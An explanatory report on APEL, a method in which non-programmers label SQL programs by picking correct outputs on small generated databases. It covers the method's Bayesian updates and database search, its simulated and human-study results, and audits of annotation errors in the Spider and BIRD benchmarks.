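# How non-programmers labelled SQL programs by choosing correct outputs (APEL)

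## The labelling problem and how APEL turns it into simple questions

APEL lets people who cannot read code pick the correct program from a list written by a language model. Zhong, Snell and colleagues introduced it in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (2023) and tested it on SQL, the standard language for querying databases made of tables. The person labelling, called the annotator, never sees a program. APEL shows the annotator a question in ordinary English, a database of a few rows and several possible answers, and asks only which answer is right. Each choice counts in favour of the programs that return the chosen answer. After each annotator has made at most three such choices, APEL outputs the most probable program.

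In the task called text-to-SQL, a system receives an English question, called an utterance, and a schema, which describes a database's tables and columns and the rules linking them. The system must produce a SQL program that answers the utterance on any database with that schema. "How old is the youngest person?" needs only a short program, `SELECT MIN(age) FROM people`, but most useful questions need longer ones.

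APEL is also a small example of scalable oversight, the search for methods that help people supervise AI on tasks they could not judge unaided. Zhong's lecture slides, *Scalable Oversight for Advanced AI System*, describe the worry that developers train models to please human raters, and that what raters approve will increasingly differ from what is correct when they lack the time or expertise to tell. SQL is convenient for studying this problem because experts can work out the right program afterwards and score the non-experts against it.

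### Why correct programs matter and what they cost

A language model improves at text-to-SQL by training on utterances paired with programs that someone has marked as correct. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common form of training, the model writes a program, the computer runs it, and the model earns a reward if the result matches that of the reference program. If the reference program is faulty, the model is rewarded for wrong answers and penalised for right ones.

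In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) measured how much errors in training data hurt models on BIRD, a text-to-SQL benchmark from 2023 that is still widely used. They sampled 600 training items, corrected the 372 that contained errors, and trained five models on each version. The models trained on the original labels scored 5.7 to 12.1% lower. Models also reproduce particular mistakes from their training data. In *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, Zhu and Choi (2026) examined the keyword DISTINCT, which keeps a query from counting the same item twice. A model trained on uncorrected data used it correctly in only 5 of the 30 problems that required it.

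Experts are the obvious people to write these labels, but they are expensive. To build the Spider dataset, on which APEL was tested, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Spider*, had 11 computer science students work for about 1,000 hours. This produced 10,181 questions and 5,693 distinct SQL queries over 200 databases. The students had to learn each schema as well as write the queries, and other annotators then reviewed the SQL and the English before a final check. BIRD cost 97,654 US dollars for 12,751 question–program pairs, according to Li, Hui and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?*, or roughly 7.66 dollars a pair, including the work on the databases. Two annotators independently wrote SQL for each BIRD question, and experts settled the cases where the two results differed. Li and colleagues reasoned that two skilled people would rarely reach the same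 wrong result on a large database.

Later audits cast doubt on that reasoning. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found errors in 263 of 498 items (52.8%) from a standard subset of BIRD, and in 76 of the 121 items (62.8%) they could check in Spider 2.0-Snow, a harder successor to Spider. Those counts include ambiguous questions and mistaken background notes, so the SQL itself was wrong less often. But Zhu and Choi, who counted SQL errors separately, had to correct the SQL in 52.1% of about 2,500 BIRD training items. The most common type of error in Jin and Zhu's audit was misunderstanding the data or the schema, which two annotators can easily do in the same way.

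Many of the faults are easy to miss. One Spider 2.0 query gives a map function the latitude and then the longitude, but the function expects longitude first. Several BIRD queries use BETWEEN, which includes the end values, for questions that exclude them. As late as October 2026, *SALUS*, a study of automated auditing, listed a BIRD program that ends in LIMIT 1 and so returns only one account when several tie.

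Experts also make mistakes when they correct such programs. In Zhu and Choi's project, one expert corrected each item using a checklist and a second expert reviewed the correction. Of the first-round corrections, 16.2% failed this review, and some items went through four rounds.

### Cats, dogs and two students called Alex

Zhong and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the utterance "Find the first name of students who have both cat and dog pets." Two candidate programs look almost alike. Both are shown below in simplified form, with pet ownership gathered into one table.

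```
-- Compares first names
SELECT first_name FROM owners WHERE pet = 'cat'
INTERSECT
SELECT first_name FROM owners WHERE pet = 'dog'

-- Compares student IDs
SELECT first_name FROM students WHERE id IN
  (SELECT id FROM owners WHERE pet = 'cat'
   INTERSECT
   SELECT id FROM owners WHERE pet = 'dog')
```

The name-comparing program collects the first names of cat owners and the first names of dog owners, then keeps the names on both lists. The ID-comparing program does the same with student numbers and looks up the names at the end. Only the ID-comparing program is correct, because two students can have the same first name. In the real versions, each half of the comparison joins three tables, which makes the difference even harder to see. In the slides, Zhong marks the faulty program as an expert's work.

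A database of two students settles the matter:

| Student ID | First name | Last name | Pet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Alex | Pan | Cat |
| B | Alex | Wei | Dog |

On these rows, the name-comparing program returns "Alex" and the ID-comparing program returns nothing. A non-programmer can see that neither Alex owns both animals, so the empty result is correct. By choosing it, the annotator rejects the name-comparing program, which an expert wrote, without knowing about that program.

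The two programs would often have returned the same result on an arbitrary database, since the error appears only when a cat owner and a dog owner share a name. Such coincidental agreement is common. While training a text-to-SQL model, Zhu and Choi ran a formal equivalence checker on the programs whose results had matched the reference. On average, it showed that 32.8% of them were not equivalent to the reference. The question therefore needs a database on which the candidates give different results, and APEL searches for one automatically, as the next section describes.

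### Building the list of candidates

APEL starts from a seed parser, a language model that turns an utterance into candidate programs. Zhong and colleagues used Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. Each prompt contained the schema, up to eight worked pairs of questions and SQL programs for the same database, and the new utterance. Some pairs were random and others resembled the new utterance in wording. They varied the pairs to make 200 prompts per utterance and drew 20 completions from each, for 4,000 programs per utterance.

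They then discarded every program that would not run. Many of the remaining programs were written differently but meant the same thing, such as one that tests `age > 20` and another that tests `20 < age`. Counting these separately would split the vote for a popular reading of the question and let a less popular one win. So the researchers ran the programs on 1,000 random databases and merged those that gave identical outputs on all of them. A "candidate" in APEL is therefore a class of programs that behave alike in these tests. The merging is approximate, because two programs in a class could still differ on some other database. APEL can identify which behaviour is right, but not which program within a class is faster or more readable.

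The 16 most frequent remaining classes became the candidate list. Each candidate's share of the sampled programs became its prior, the probability that APEL gives it before anyone answers a question.

APEL can only select a program that Codex wrote, however well people answer its questions. Its accuracy therefore can't exceed the share of utterances with a correct program on the candidate list, which Zhong and colleagues call the candidate ceiling. Measured against Spider's own labels, the most frequent candidate was correct for 72% of utterances, and at least one of the top 16 was correct for 94%. Doubling the list to 32 would have raised the ceiling by only one percentage point. For the utterances that Spider ranks as hardest, the ceiling was 81%.

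These figures partly reflect the setting. Experts wrote the worked pairs in the prompts, and the pairs came from the same database as the new utterance, which makes the task easier than the usual Spider test on unfamiliar databases. As tested, APEL needs a modest number of expert labels to start, and then uses non-programmers to add more.

### The output question and the update

APEL then generates a small database, runs every candidate on it and collects the distinct outputs. The annotator sees what this report calls an output question. The screen shows the utterance at the top, the database on the left, and up to six outputs on the right in random order, followed by "none of the above". An output may be a number, a piece of text or a table.

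People make mistakes, so APEL does not take the chosen output as proof. It revises the probability of each candidate by Bayes' theorem:

$$p_t(s) \propto p_{t-1}(s)\; p(r_t \mid a_t, s(i_t))$$

Here $s$ is a candidate, $i_t$ is the database shown in round $t$, and $s(i_t)$ is the candidate's output on that database. The last factor, the likelihood, is the probability that annotator $a_t$ would give response $r_t$ if $s(i_t)$ were the right output. The sign $\propto$ means that APEL multiplies each candidate's old probability by its likelihood, then rescales the results to add up to one.

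Computing the likelihood requires an assumption about how often annotators err. While collecting answers, Zhong and colleagues assumed that every annotator responds correctly with probability 0.7 and otherwise picks an option at random. For the final results, they replaced this assumption with a model fitted to the answers, described in the section on the human study.

If every candidate's output is on the screen, a response of "none of the above" is equally unlikely under all the candidates, so this formula leaves their probabilities unchanged. APEL still selects the most probable candidate, even if the annotator is right that every output shown is wrong.

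APEL stops asking about an utterance when some candidate's probability passes 0.9, when the annotator has answered three questions, or when the search finds no further database worth asking about. Several annotators could work on the same utterance. Each started over from the prior, and the researchers combined all their responses at the end with the same formula.

### A worked example

The utterance in the following example, "How old is the youngest person from department A?", comes from Zhong's slides. The three database rows and the probabilities are invented to show the arithmetic.

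| Name | Age | Department |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 26 | A |
| Bob | 23 | A |
| Cathy | 19 | B |

Suppose the seed parser has left three candidate programs. The most probable, with a prior of 0.5, ignores the department and returns the minimum age overall. The correct program, with a prior of 0.3, returns the minimum age in department A. The third, with a prior of 0.2, returns the maximum age overall. Their outputs are 19, 23 and 26 respectively, so with "none of the above" the annotator has four options.

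An annotator who answers correctly with probability 0.7 and otherwise guesses among the four options chooses the right output with probability 0.7 + 0.3/4 = 0.775, and each wrong option with probability 0.3/4 = 0.075. If the annotator chooses 23, the correct program's weight becomes 0.3 × 0.775 = 0.2325. The other two fall to 0.5 × 0.075 = 0.0375 and 0.2 × 0.075 = 0.015. Dividing each weight by their sum, 0.285, gives the new probabilities. The last column of the table below assumes that a second database also produces three different outputs, and that the annotator again chooses the correct program's output.

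| Candidate | Output | Prior | After one answer | After two answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum age overall | 19 | 0.500 | 0.132 | 0.015 |
| Minimum age in A | 23 | 0.300 | 0.816 | 0.979 |
| Maximum age overall | 26 | 0.200 | 0.053 | 0.006 |

The first answer raises the correct program's probability from 0.30 to about 0.82, which is below the threshold. The second raises it to about 0.98, so APEL stops asking questions.

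If Cathy had been 28, the minimum age overall and the minimum age in A would both have been 23, so no answer could have distinguished those two programs.

Suppose the annotator overlooks the words "from department A" and chooses 19. The probability of the wrong favourite rises to 0.91, that of the correct program drops to 0.05, and the session ends at once. Mistakes that agree with the seed parser are the most damaging kind because they end the questioning early. But if two other annotators see the same database and both choose 23, the pooled probability of the correct program rises back to about 0.86. Under a rule of strict elimination, the first annotator's mistake would have permanently removed the correct program.

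### Forerunners

The work closest to APEL, Pasupat and Liang's *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations* (2016), tried strict elimination. Pasupat and Liang started with questions about single Wikipedia tables and the correct answer to each question. For each question, they generated every program up to a certain size that returned the correct answer, about 25,000 on average. Most of these programs were right by accident. To eliminate them, Pasupat and Liang made 30 altered copies of the table by reshuffling its contents, chose the five they expected to be most informative, and asked crowd workers for the correct answer on each.

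Removing every program that disagreed with the workers emptied the entire list for 11.3% of questions and threw out the correct group of programs for 9%. The causes included worker error, impossible data, such as a death before a birth, and differing interpretations of the question. Tolerating one disagreement per program reduced the emptied lists to 3% of questions, but the share of accidental programs removed also fell, from 92.1% (among questions where elimination had not gone wrong) to 78%. APEL reweights programs gradually, so nobody has to decide in advance how many disagreements to tolerate.

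APEL differs from this earlier method in other ways. Pasupat and Liang treated all groups of programs as equally likely at first, whereas APEL starts from the probabilities the seed parser assigns. APEL doesn't need a known answer, can handle databases of several linked tables, and chooses each new database based on the annotator's previous responses. It also tries to keep the database small, which Pasupat and Liang did not.

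Both methods build on an older one, programming by example, in which a user supplies sample inputs with the desired outputs and the computer looks for a program that fits them. The first version of the APEL paper was titled *Active Programming by Example with a Natural Language Prior* (2022). Traditionally, users must write the examples themselves, which takes time and foresight. Someone who has not thought of two students sharing a name will not write the example that exposes the faulty cat-and-dog program. APEL writes the inputs and offers a choice of outputs, so the annotator only needs to recognise the right one.

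Other researchers had instead shown non-experts an English paraphrase of the program, or asked them whether the program should refer to a particular column. Zhong and colleagues think it is unrealistic to expect people to recognise a complex program from a paraphrase. The cat-and-dog pair supports this, since the paraphrase "students' first names that appear among both cat owners and dog owners" sounds very much like what the question asked for.

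## Finding a small database that separates the candidates, tested with a simulated annotator

The database in an output question has to separate the candidates and still be small enough for a person to read. These aims conflict because a larger database exposes more differences between programs. Zhong and colleagues compromised by looking for the most informative database below a fixed size.

### Information gain

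Information gain is the expected fall in uncertainty about which candidate is correct. Entropy measures that uncertainty in bits:

$$H(p) = -\sum_s p(s)\,\log_2 p(s)$$

Two equally likely candidates have an entropy of 1 bit, four have 2 bits, and a single certain candidate has none. Before round $t$, APEL scores a possible database $i$ as follows:

$$\mathrm{IG}(i) = H(p_{t-1}) - \mathbb{E}_{r_t}\left[H(p_t)\right]$$

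The first term is the current entropy. The second is the average entropy after the annotator's response $r_t$, with each possible response weighted by how likely it is under the current probabilities. APEL looks for the database with the highest score among those that fit the schema and have at most 30 rows across all tables. If two databases tie, it takes the smaller.

The three candidates in the earlier example about ages, with priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, have an entropy of 1.49 bits. They return 19, 23 and 26 on the three-row database, so one answer from an annotator who never errs would identify the correct program, a gain of the full 1.49 bits. Without Cathy's row, the minimum age overall is 23, the same as the minimum in department A. An answer of 26 would still identify the correct program, but an answer of 23, which has a probability of 0.8, would leave two candidates and 0.954 bits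 of uncertainty between them. The gain is therefore 1.485 − 0.8 × 0.954, or about 0.72 bits. APEL's allowance for annotator errors reduces the two gains to about 0.67 and 0.30 bits, but the three-row database still has the larger gain.

APEL picks the best next question and does not plan beyond it. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, worked out how many questions such a procedure can need if every answer is right. Their method applies to general programs and stops once one candidate's probability passes one half. Suppose each answer yields at least $\gamma$ bits and the correct candidate starts with a probability $p$ of at most one half. The method then stops after at most

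$$\left\lfloor \frac{1}{\gamma}\log_2\frac{1}{2p} \right\rfloor + 1$$

questions. For a correct program with a prior of 0.05 and answers worth at least half a bit each, that makes seven. The method can still return the wrong program. This happens when a candidate that the language model thought more likely gives the right output on every input in the questions.

### From a large random database to a small one

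Zhong and colleagues call their search "fuzz-then-drop", after fuzzing, the software-testing practice of running a program on large numbers of random inputs. It works as follows:

1. Generate many large random databases that fit the schema, and keep the one with the highest information gain.
2. Delete a random 5% of its records. If the gain falls, undo the deletion and try another random 5%, up to 20 times. If every attempt loses information, accept the one that loses least.
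3. Repeat the deletions many times. Of all the databases along the way with 30 records or fewer, keep the most informative.
4. Run the whole procedure three times and take the best result.
5. Remove the tables and columns that no candidate mentions.

The search is more likely to find a coincidence that separates two programs, such as a shared first name, if it starts with a large database. The deletions then remove whatever is not needed to show the difference. The result is not guaranteed to be the best possible database. An algorithm from 2019 provably finds the smallest set of records on which two programs differ, but it handles only a restricted part of SQL and cannot maximise information gain over a whole list of candidates.

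The search for one database can take several minutes, and the simulation described below used about 240 processor hours for 524 utterances. An annotator cannot wait that long between questions, so for the human study the researchers computed databases in advance for each sequence of answers a person might give. This took about 100 processor hours for 240 utterances. For seven of those utterances, the computation reached a 40-minute limit before it had covered every sequence.

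### Fixes for confusing databases

This search alone produces databases that are informative but strange. Random cell values make no sense to someone unfamiliar with databases, so APEL copies values from the sample database that Spider supplies for each schema, sometimes with a small change such as adding 1 to a whole number. Sensible values can still combine into an absurd record, such as one that places the United States in Asia, so APEL favors starting with the sample database's own records. It also favors keeping a column's values unique if they are unique in the sample, because two people with the same name confuse annotators.

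Very small databases can confuse annotators. The highest age among no people is NULL, SQL's marker for a missing or undefined value, and Zhong and colleagues found that this puzzled annotators without a computing background. They therefore added a dummy candidate that always returns NULL, with a probability of 1/16. If the real candidates also return NULL on a database, that database cannot separate them from the dummy, so the database gets a lower score. They also gave small probabilities to simplified copies of the candidates, without their filters or without functions such as MIN. If department A had only one member, finding "the youngest person in department A" would require no comparison of ages, and the question might look like a trick. The simplified copies push the search towards a database in which the department has at least two members.

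Each fix gives up some information to make the question easier. APEL treats three of them as optional: starting from the sample records, avoiding repeated values, and keeping to a stricter limit of 15 records. It first tries to satisfy all three, then tries the other combinations until it finds a database with positive information gain. It leaves combinations that allow repeated values until last.

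This order has a drawback for the cat-and-dog utterance, where the faulty program fails only if two students share a first name. If the sample contains no repeated first names, APEL will show two students called Alex only after the databases with distinct names fail to separate any candidates. While other wrong programs remain on the list, the questions will tend to be about those, so the shared-name error will come up in a later round, if at all.

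### Results with a simulated annotator

To test the search without human mistakes, Zhong and colleagues replaced the annotator with a program that ran Spider's own SQL label on each database and chose the matching output. They used the evaluation split, the half of Spider's development set that they had not used to design the method. For comparison, they asked a single question per utterance using Spider's sample database instead of a generated one. The table gives the percentage of utterances for which each method selected the program that matched Spider's label.

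| Spider's difficulty level | Codex's first choice | Spider's database, one question | APEL, up to three questions | Candidate ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87 | 98 | 93 | 98 |
| Medium | 80 | 90 | 95 | 96 |
| Hard | 56 | 83 | 97 | 98 |
| Extra hard | 45 | 66 | 75 | 81 |
| All | 72 | 86 | 91 | 94 |

APEL selected a correct program for 91% of utterances, asking an average of 1.8 questions about each. Codex's first choice was correct for 72%, and a correct program was among the candidates for 94%. Most of the improvement was on hard utterances, where Codex's list often included the right program but ranked another one first. The search settings made little difference, and accuracy was also 91% when the search deleted 20% of the records at a time or restarted fewer times.

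After a single question, APEL reached 81% accuracy, five points below the result with the Spider database, so a single generated database was no more informative than Spider's. APEL's lead in accuracy comes from asking follow-up questions, each on a new database chosen based on the previous answers. On easy utterances it stayed behind even with three questions, perhaps because the limits on size and repeated values hid some differences.

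APEL's clear advantage was that its databases were much smaller. They contained 10 records on average for all the questions about an utterance combined, while Spider's contained 33,295. A person could not answer a question by reading 33,295 records, though a simulated annotator can answer one about a database of that size.

### The same method on regular expressions

Zhong and colleagues also tried APEL on regular expressions, patterns that accept some strings and reject others. A typical utterance describes three strings separated by commas, each built from certain letters followed by one to four digits. GPT-4 was the seed parser, with 50 expert-labelled examples to draw on, and the ten most frequent classes of programs formed the candidate list. The annotator only has to say whether the pattern should accept or reject a given string.

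An answer to a yes-or-no question carries at most 1 bit of information, and comes close to that when the candidates that accept the string hold about half of the total probability. For every pair of candidates, the researchers sampled 200 strings on which the two disagreed. They then chose the string with the highest information gain, or the shortest one in a tie. The baseline method only checked GPT-4's top candidate, by asking about a string that it accepts.

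GPT-4's first choice was correct for 64% of utterances, and the highest accuracy possible by selecting among the candidates was 77%. With at most three questions to a simulated annotator, APEL reached 77% and the baseline reached 68%. APEL's strings were also shorter, averaging 5.3 characters against the baseline's 11.6. Since both methods received perfect answers to the same kind of question, the nine-point difference is good evidence that choosing inputs by information gain helps.

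### What perfect answers leave out

The simulated annotator answers from the same label later used to score the result. The 91% therefore measures how well a few questions can recover a given program. It doesn't measure whether the label is correct, and wrong labels turned out to be common in Spider.

The simulation also does not measure effort. The simulated annotator is never confused, so the fixes for confusing databases can only lower its accuracy, and their benefit does not appear in these figures. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the number of records is a crude measure of difficulty. A table with only eight rows is hard for a person if the task is to average eight nine-digit numbers, and following a link between two tables is harder than reading one. They suggest estimating the mental steps each question requires and choosing the question that gives the most information per unit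 of effort, but they did not build this.

Some questions also have no right answer for a person to find. In "houses or apartments with more than 1 room", the condition on rooms may or may not apply to houses, and the simulated annotator uses the reading in the Spider label. The database may also make no sense. To separate a program that sorts people by birthday from one that sorts them by age, APEL has to show people whose ages contradict their birthdays.

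### Searching with a solver

Random search also cannot prove that two candidates are equivalent, because they may differ on a database that APEL never generated. The random tests that APEL uses to merge programs have the same weakness.

*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025), a newer method, searches with a solver instead of at random. A solver is a program that finds values meeting a set of logical conditions or proves that there are none. SpotIt treats the cells of a database as unknowns, translates two queries into conditions on those cells, and adds the condition that the results differ. If one query selects rows with `id > 1` and the other rows with `id > 2`, the solver finds a table with a single row whose `id` is 2. SpotIt begins with one row per table and goes up to five, then runs both queries on any database it finds to confirm the difference. Successful searches took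 less than four seconds on average.

Klopfenstein and colleagues used SpotIt to check scores on the BIRD benchmark, which counts a system's query as correct if it returns the same result as the expert's query on one fixed database. They applied SpotIt to the passing queries of ten systems and report that measured accuracy fell by 11.3 to 14.2 percentage points. Their detailed results give slightly different ranges, of 9.8 to 13.5 points for the solver alone and 10.2 to 14.3 when they also tried each database found for one system on the others. Not all of these differences were the systems' errors. In a sample of 50, the system's query was mainly at fault in 26%, and the expert's query was at fault more often.

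If SpotIt finds two queries equivalent, no database with up to five rows per table can separate them. APEL's search gives no such guarantee. Five rows seem to be enough for most purposes, since raising the limit above three exposed few further differences for the system the researchers examined. But the guarantee covers only queries that the solver can process. It could process 94 to 97% of the query pairs for the ten systems on BIRD, but on the harder Spider 2.0 it could process only 51% for one system and 61% for another.

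A solver-based tool can lose its advantage over random search if it doesn't support many of the queries. In *ParSEval*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2025) compared several tools on 979 pairs of BIRD queries that they had labelled by hand as non-equivalent. A random generator of the kind APEL builds on exposed the difference in 76% of the pairs. VeriEQL, the solver-based tool that SpotIt later extended, did so in only 46%, and ParSEval, which combines a solver with assigned values, did so in 91%. Random search did badly on differences that depend on a coincidence. For example, two queries for the highest-rated player may give different results only when players tie for first place, and random ratings seldom tie.

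SpotIt's databases are small, but they are not meant for annotators. The solver accepts any value that meets the conditions, so a patient's sex may be "1" and a district may be called "2147483648". It also compares queries one pair at a time, without considering how probable each one is, whereas APEL tries to split a whole list of candidates with one question. APEL could use such a solver to check its merged classes, or to look for a database when random search fails, but it would still need a measure of what people find easy.

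*SpotIt+* (Tremante, He and colleagues, 2026) later made the solver's databases more realistic. It extracted rules from BIRD's databases, such as the permitted values of a column, and used a language model to discard or loosen rules that looked accidental. A job title could then be "Secretary" instead of a string of digits, though some placeholder values remained. With these rules, the fall in measured accuracy shrank from about 9–12 points to about 6–9, because some of the differences had depended on unrealistic data.

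Other researchers have used language models to decide which output is correct. In Li, Ou and colleagues' *DPC* (2026), language models build a small database that separates the two leading candidates, and another model writes a Python program to answer the question on it. This improved accuracy by up to 2.2 points over strong existing methods such as choosing the most common result. Kikot, Shulgin and Xu (2026), in *Data-aware candidate selection in NL2SQL translation via small separating instances*, instead took a few rows from the real database, which keeps the data realistic, and asked a model for the answer directly. The model's misreadings were the main obstacle. On one question, which asked which of two clients were women with both a credit card and a loan, it answered wrongly in 23 to 35% of attempts, depending on the table format.

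## The study with 11 non-programmers

With a simulated annotator who never made mistakes, APEL came within three points of the highest accuracy its candidate programs allowed. Zhong and colleagues then tested it with 11 university students, who answered questions about the correct outputs for 240 utterances. The researchers drew the utterances at random from the evaluation split, balanced across its databases. None of the students had or was pursuing a computer science degree, and none had any experience with SQL.

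### How the students worked

Each student first watched a 12-minute video that explained how tables refer to one another and worked through examples. In one example, two singers had the same name but different identity numbers, so they counted as two people. In another, a table placed Brazil in Europe, and the students learned to trust the table over their own knowledge of geography. The narrator warned that most mistakes came from careless reading, such as overlooking the "no" in a question about battles with no ships lost.

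The researchers divided the utterances into eight units of 30, each of which took one to two hours. Students chose how many units to do. They completed 20 in total, so an average of 2.5 people worked on each utterance. Students earned 15 US dollars per unit. They received a bonus of 5 dollars if they agreed with the researchers' corrected answers more than 85% of the time, or 10 dollars if they agreed more than 95% of the time.

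Each student answered an average of 1.84 questions per utterance, using databases of about eight records. They had four minutes per question. Pointing at a value highlighted every matching value in the database and the outputs, and students could merge linked tables or hide ones they didn't need.

If a student's last answer about an utterance disagreed with Spider's label, the interface asked why the student had not chosen Spider's answer. Attentive students could have learned some of the patterns in Spider's labels this way, including mistakes.

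### Estimating error rates without the right answers

The students chose the correct output 72% of the time. The researchers could calculate this because they had a gold standard, the set of programs they treated as correct. Someone labelling new data would have no gold standard, so APEL needs another way to estimate how much to trust each person.

During the study, APEL assumed that everyone guessed at random 30% of the time. For the final results, Zhong and colleagues replaced this figure with an estimate for each annotator $a$ and database $d$:

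$$g_{a,d} = \sigma(\alpha_a + \beta_d + b)$$

Here $g_{a,d}$ is the probability of a random guess. The number $\alpha_a$ is higher for a less reliable annotator, $\beta_d$ is higher for a harder database, and $b$ is a shared baseline. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns their sum into a probability.

The researchers chose the values that made the students' actual answers as probable as possible. For one utterance $u$ with $T$ answers, that probability is

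$$P_u = \sum_s p_0(s)\, L_1(s)\, L_2(s) \cdots L_T(s)$$

Each $L_t(s)$ is the likelihood of answer $t$ if candidate $s$ were correct, calculated as in APEL's update but with the new guessing rates. Their product is the probability of all the answers if $s$ were correct. The sum weights each candidate by its prior $p_0(s)$, so the calculation doesn't require knowing which candidate is correct. In practice, annotators get a low estimated error rate if they tend to agree with the other annotators and with the programs to which Codex assigned high probability.

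The estimate can change the result considerably. Suppose a question has four options, each matching a different candidate. An answer from someone who guesses 10% of the time multiplies the odds of the chosen candidate against any other by 37 (0.925 divided by 0.025). If the person guesses half the time, the factor is only 5.

Zhong and colleagues checked the estimates against the gold standard. Given one right answer and one wrong one, the model rated the right one as more likely to be correct 68% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. Its mean squared error was 0.185, slightly lower than the 0.20 from always predicting the true average of 72%. The estimates were therefore useful but rough. They also overstate the reliability of students who make the same mistake as Codex.

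### Results by difficulty

The table gives the percentage of utterances for which each method produced a correct program. In the second row, APEL used the answers of one randomly chosen student and eliminated every program whose output didn't match those answers.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extra hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex's first choice | 78 | 65 | 43 | 36 | 59 |
| One student, strict elimination | 75 | 71 | 65 | 49 | 67 |
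| APEL, all answers combined | 83 | 80 | 73 | 47 | 75 |
| Spider's experts | 93 | 78 | 63 | 50 | 75 |
| Candidate ceiling | 91 | 91 | 92 | 69 | 88 |

APEL raised accuracy from 59% to 75%. Perfect selection from Codex's candidates would have reached 88%, so the students' answers gained 16 of the 29 percentage points available. The students did best on hard utterances, gaining 30 of 49 points, and worst on extra hard ones, gaining 11 of 33.

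When a correct program was on the list, APEL selected it about 85% of the time (75 divided by 88), although individual answers were right only 72% of the time. Codex's prior and the repeated questions made up for some of the mistakes. With one student and strict elimination, accuracy on easy utterances fell below that of Codex alone, because wrong answers eliminated correct programs that Codex had ranked first. The full method was eight points more accurate overall, but it used more people and also weighted their answers, so the comparison does not show how much each change contributed.

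APEL and Spider's experts both scored 75% overall, but APEL was ten points worse on easy utterances and ten points better on hard ones. On easy utterances, even perfect answers could not have matched the experts' 93%, because only 91% had a correct program among APEL's candidates. On hard ones, the experts had to write complicated programs, while the students still only had to read a small table.

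Each of the four levels contains 60 utterances on average, so a difference of ten points is only about six utterances. The overall tie is also uncertain, because an accuracy of 75% on 240 utterances has a margin of error of five or six points. APEL's advantage over Codex was statistically significant, but the researchers reported no significance test comparing APEL with the experts.

APEL also had help from Codex, which wrote the starting programs after seeing expert-labelled examples, while Spider's experts wrote theirs from scratch. But the experts had the advantage of knowing what they had meant to ask, because Yu and colleagues had the same people write the questions and the programs in the Spider project.

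### Where the experts' 75% comes from

Spider's labels could not be used to judge the experts who wrote them, so two of APEL's authors used APEL to annotate all 240 utterances themselves and discussed every question on which they disagreed. When their agreed answer differed from the output of Spider's program, they examined the program and corrected it if they thought their answer was strictly better. They changed 61 programs and left 179 unchanged, which gives the experts' score of 75%.

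This gives the authors a lot of influence over the result. They designed APEL and built the standard by answering the same kind of question as the students. They also made the video that taught the students how to read such questions, so the students were likely to share their interpretations. As precautions, they kept Spider's program whenever the question was ambiguous and wrote down a reason for each correction. Spider's corresponding author, Tao Yu, endorsed the corrections. Yu had earlier written a paper with two of APEL's authors, but had no obvious reason to exaggerate the faults in his own dataset.

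The method could also have favoured the experts, because APEL exposes an error in a Spider program only if some Codex candidate returns a different output on a database that the search finds. Other errors could have stayed in the gold standard and counted as correct.

Later audits suggest that the 25% error rate the authors found is plausible. *SALUS*, the automated audit from October 2026, puts the rate for Spider's whole development set at about 27%. It combines the verdicts of several language models, and its developers measured its accuracy on BIRD, where they had hand-checked labels. Researchers in a separate human audit, which the *SALUS* paper cites, found errors in 37.7% of Spider's test set. But these audits define errors differently, so similar error rates do not show that they would reject the same programs.

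### What the experts got wrong

Zhong and colleagues give examples of the faults they corrected. All of these programs look reasonable at first sight.

| Question | What Spider's program does | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the youngest person? | Sorts people by age and returns the first | Leaves out anyone of the same age |
| List singer names and number of concerts for each singer. | Uses INNER JOIN, which keeps only singers who appear in the concert records | Leaves out singers with no concerts, whom LEFT JOIN would keep |
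| How many countries have a republic government form? | Counts only entries that read exactly "Republic" | Misses a "Federal Republic" |
| Which recording company was founded the earliest? | Finds the company that records the oldest orchestra | The year belongs to the orchestra, so the database cannot answer |

They also corrected programs that mishandled missing values, for example when looking for the highest value in a column with empty cells.

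The correct response to the recording-company question is "not enough information", but neither Spider nor APEL offers that option. A student noticed the problem and reported it in a comment box, but the researchers did not feed comments into APEL, so the report could not affect the label.

Some of the faults were deliberate simplifications. According to Zhong and colleagues, Spider's creators preferred short, plausible programs to make the task easier, because the models of the time performed poorly. The training and test labels followed the same conventions, so comparisons between models were still consistent. The conventions matter more when someone uses the program to get a real answer.

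Researchers disagree about whether a program that ignores ties is wrong. Pourreza and Rafiei (2023), in *Evaluating Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Models and Benchmarks*, found that the results of 22.6% of Spider's development queries could depend on how the program handles ties. Most of these queries end in LIMIT 1, which returns a single row. When a question does not say what to do about a tie, they accept both a program that returns everyone who tied and one that returns a single person. Zhong and colleagues argue that people prefer to see everyone, and they count the single-row version as wrong. They do not report how many of their 61 corrections involved ties. The experts' score would rise by about four points for every ten corrections withdrawn, so accepting both readings could put the experts ahead of APEL instead of level with it. Codex's score would probably rise too, which would shrink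 the students' contribution.

Pourreza and Rafiei also found clear mistakes. They re-examined the development queries that two leading models had failed and judged 33% of Spider's reference programs for those queries to be incorrect. This rate can't be applied to the whole dataset, because a faulty reference program can make a good model appear to fail.

### What the students found difficult

In informal interviews, some students called the work boring and said they would not want to do it again. Most questions were straightforward, but a few required tedious arithmetic, such as adding 170,115 and 50,456. The video recommended a calculator, but students still found these questions tiring.

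Vague utterances caused a different problem. One asked how many friends Kyle has, and the database contained two students called Kyle. Participants were supposed to make a best guess and report the ambiguity, but some spent a long time trying to work out what the question meant. The researchers suggest letting people rate their confidence instead of forcing them to commit to one option. Whoever uses the label could also treat a low rating as a sign that the question needs rewriting.

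Accuracy varied greatly between students and between databases. The researchers propose sending each question to someone likely to answer it well. In this study, the method did not match students to questions, and students chose only how many units to do.

### Comparisons the study did not make

The study did not ask other non-programmers to choose between English paraphrases of the programs, or programmers to choose between the programs themselves. The 16-point gain shows that the students' answers were informative, but without these groups it does not measure how much easier or more accurate output questions are than the alternatives.

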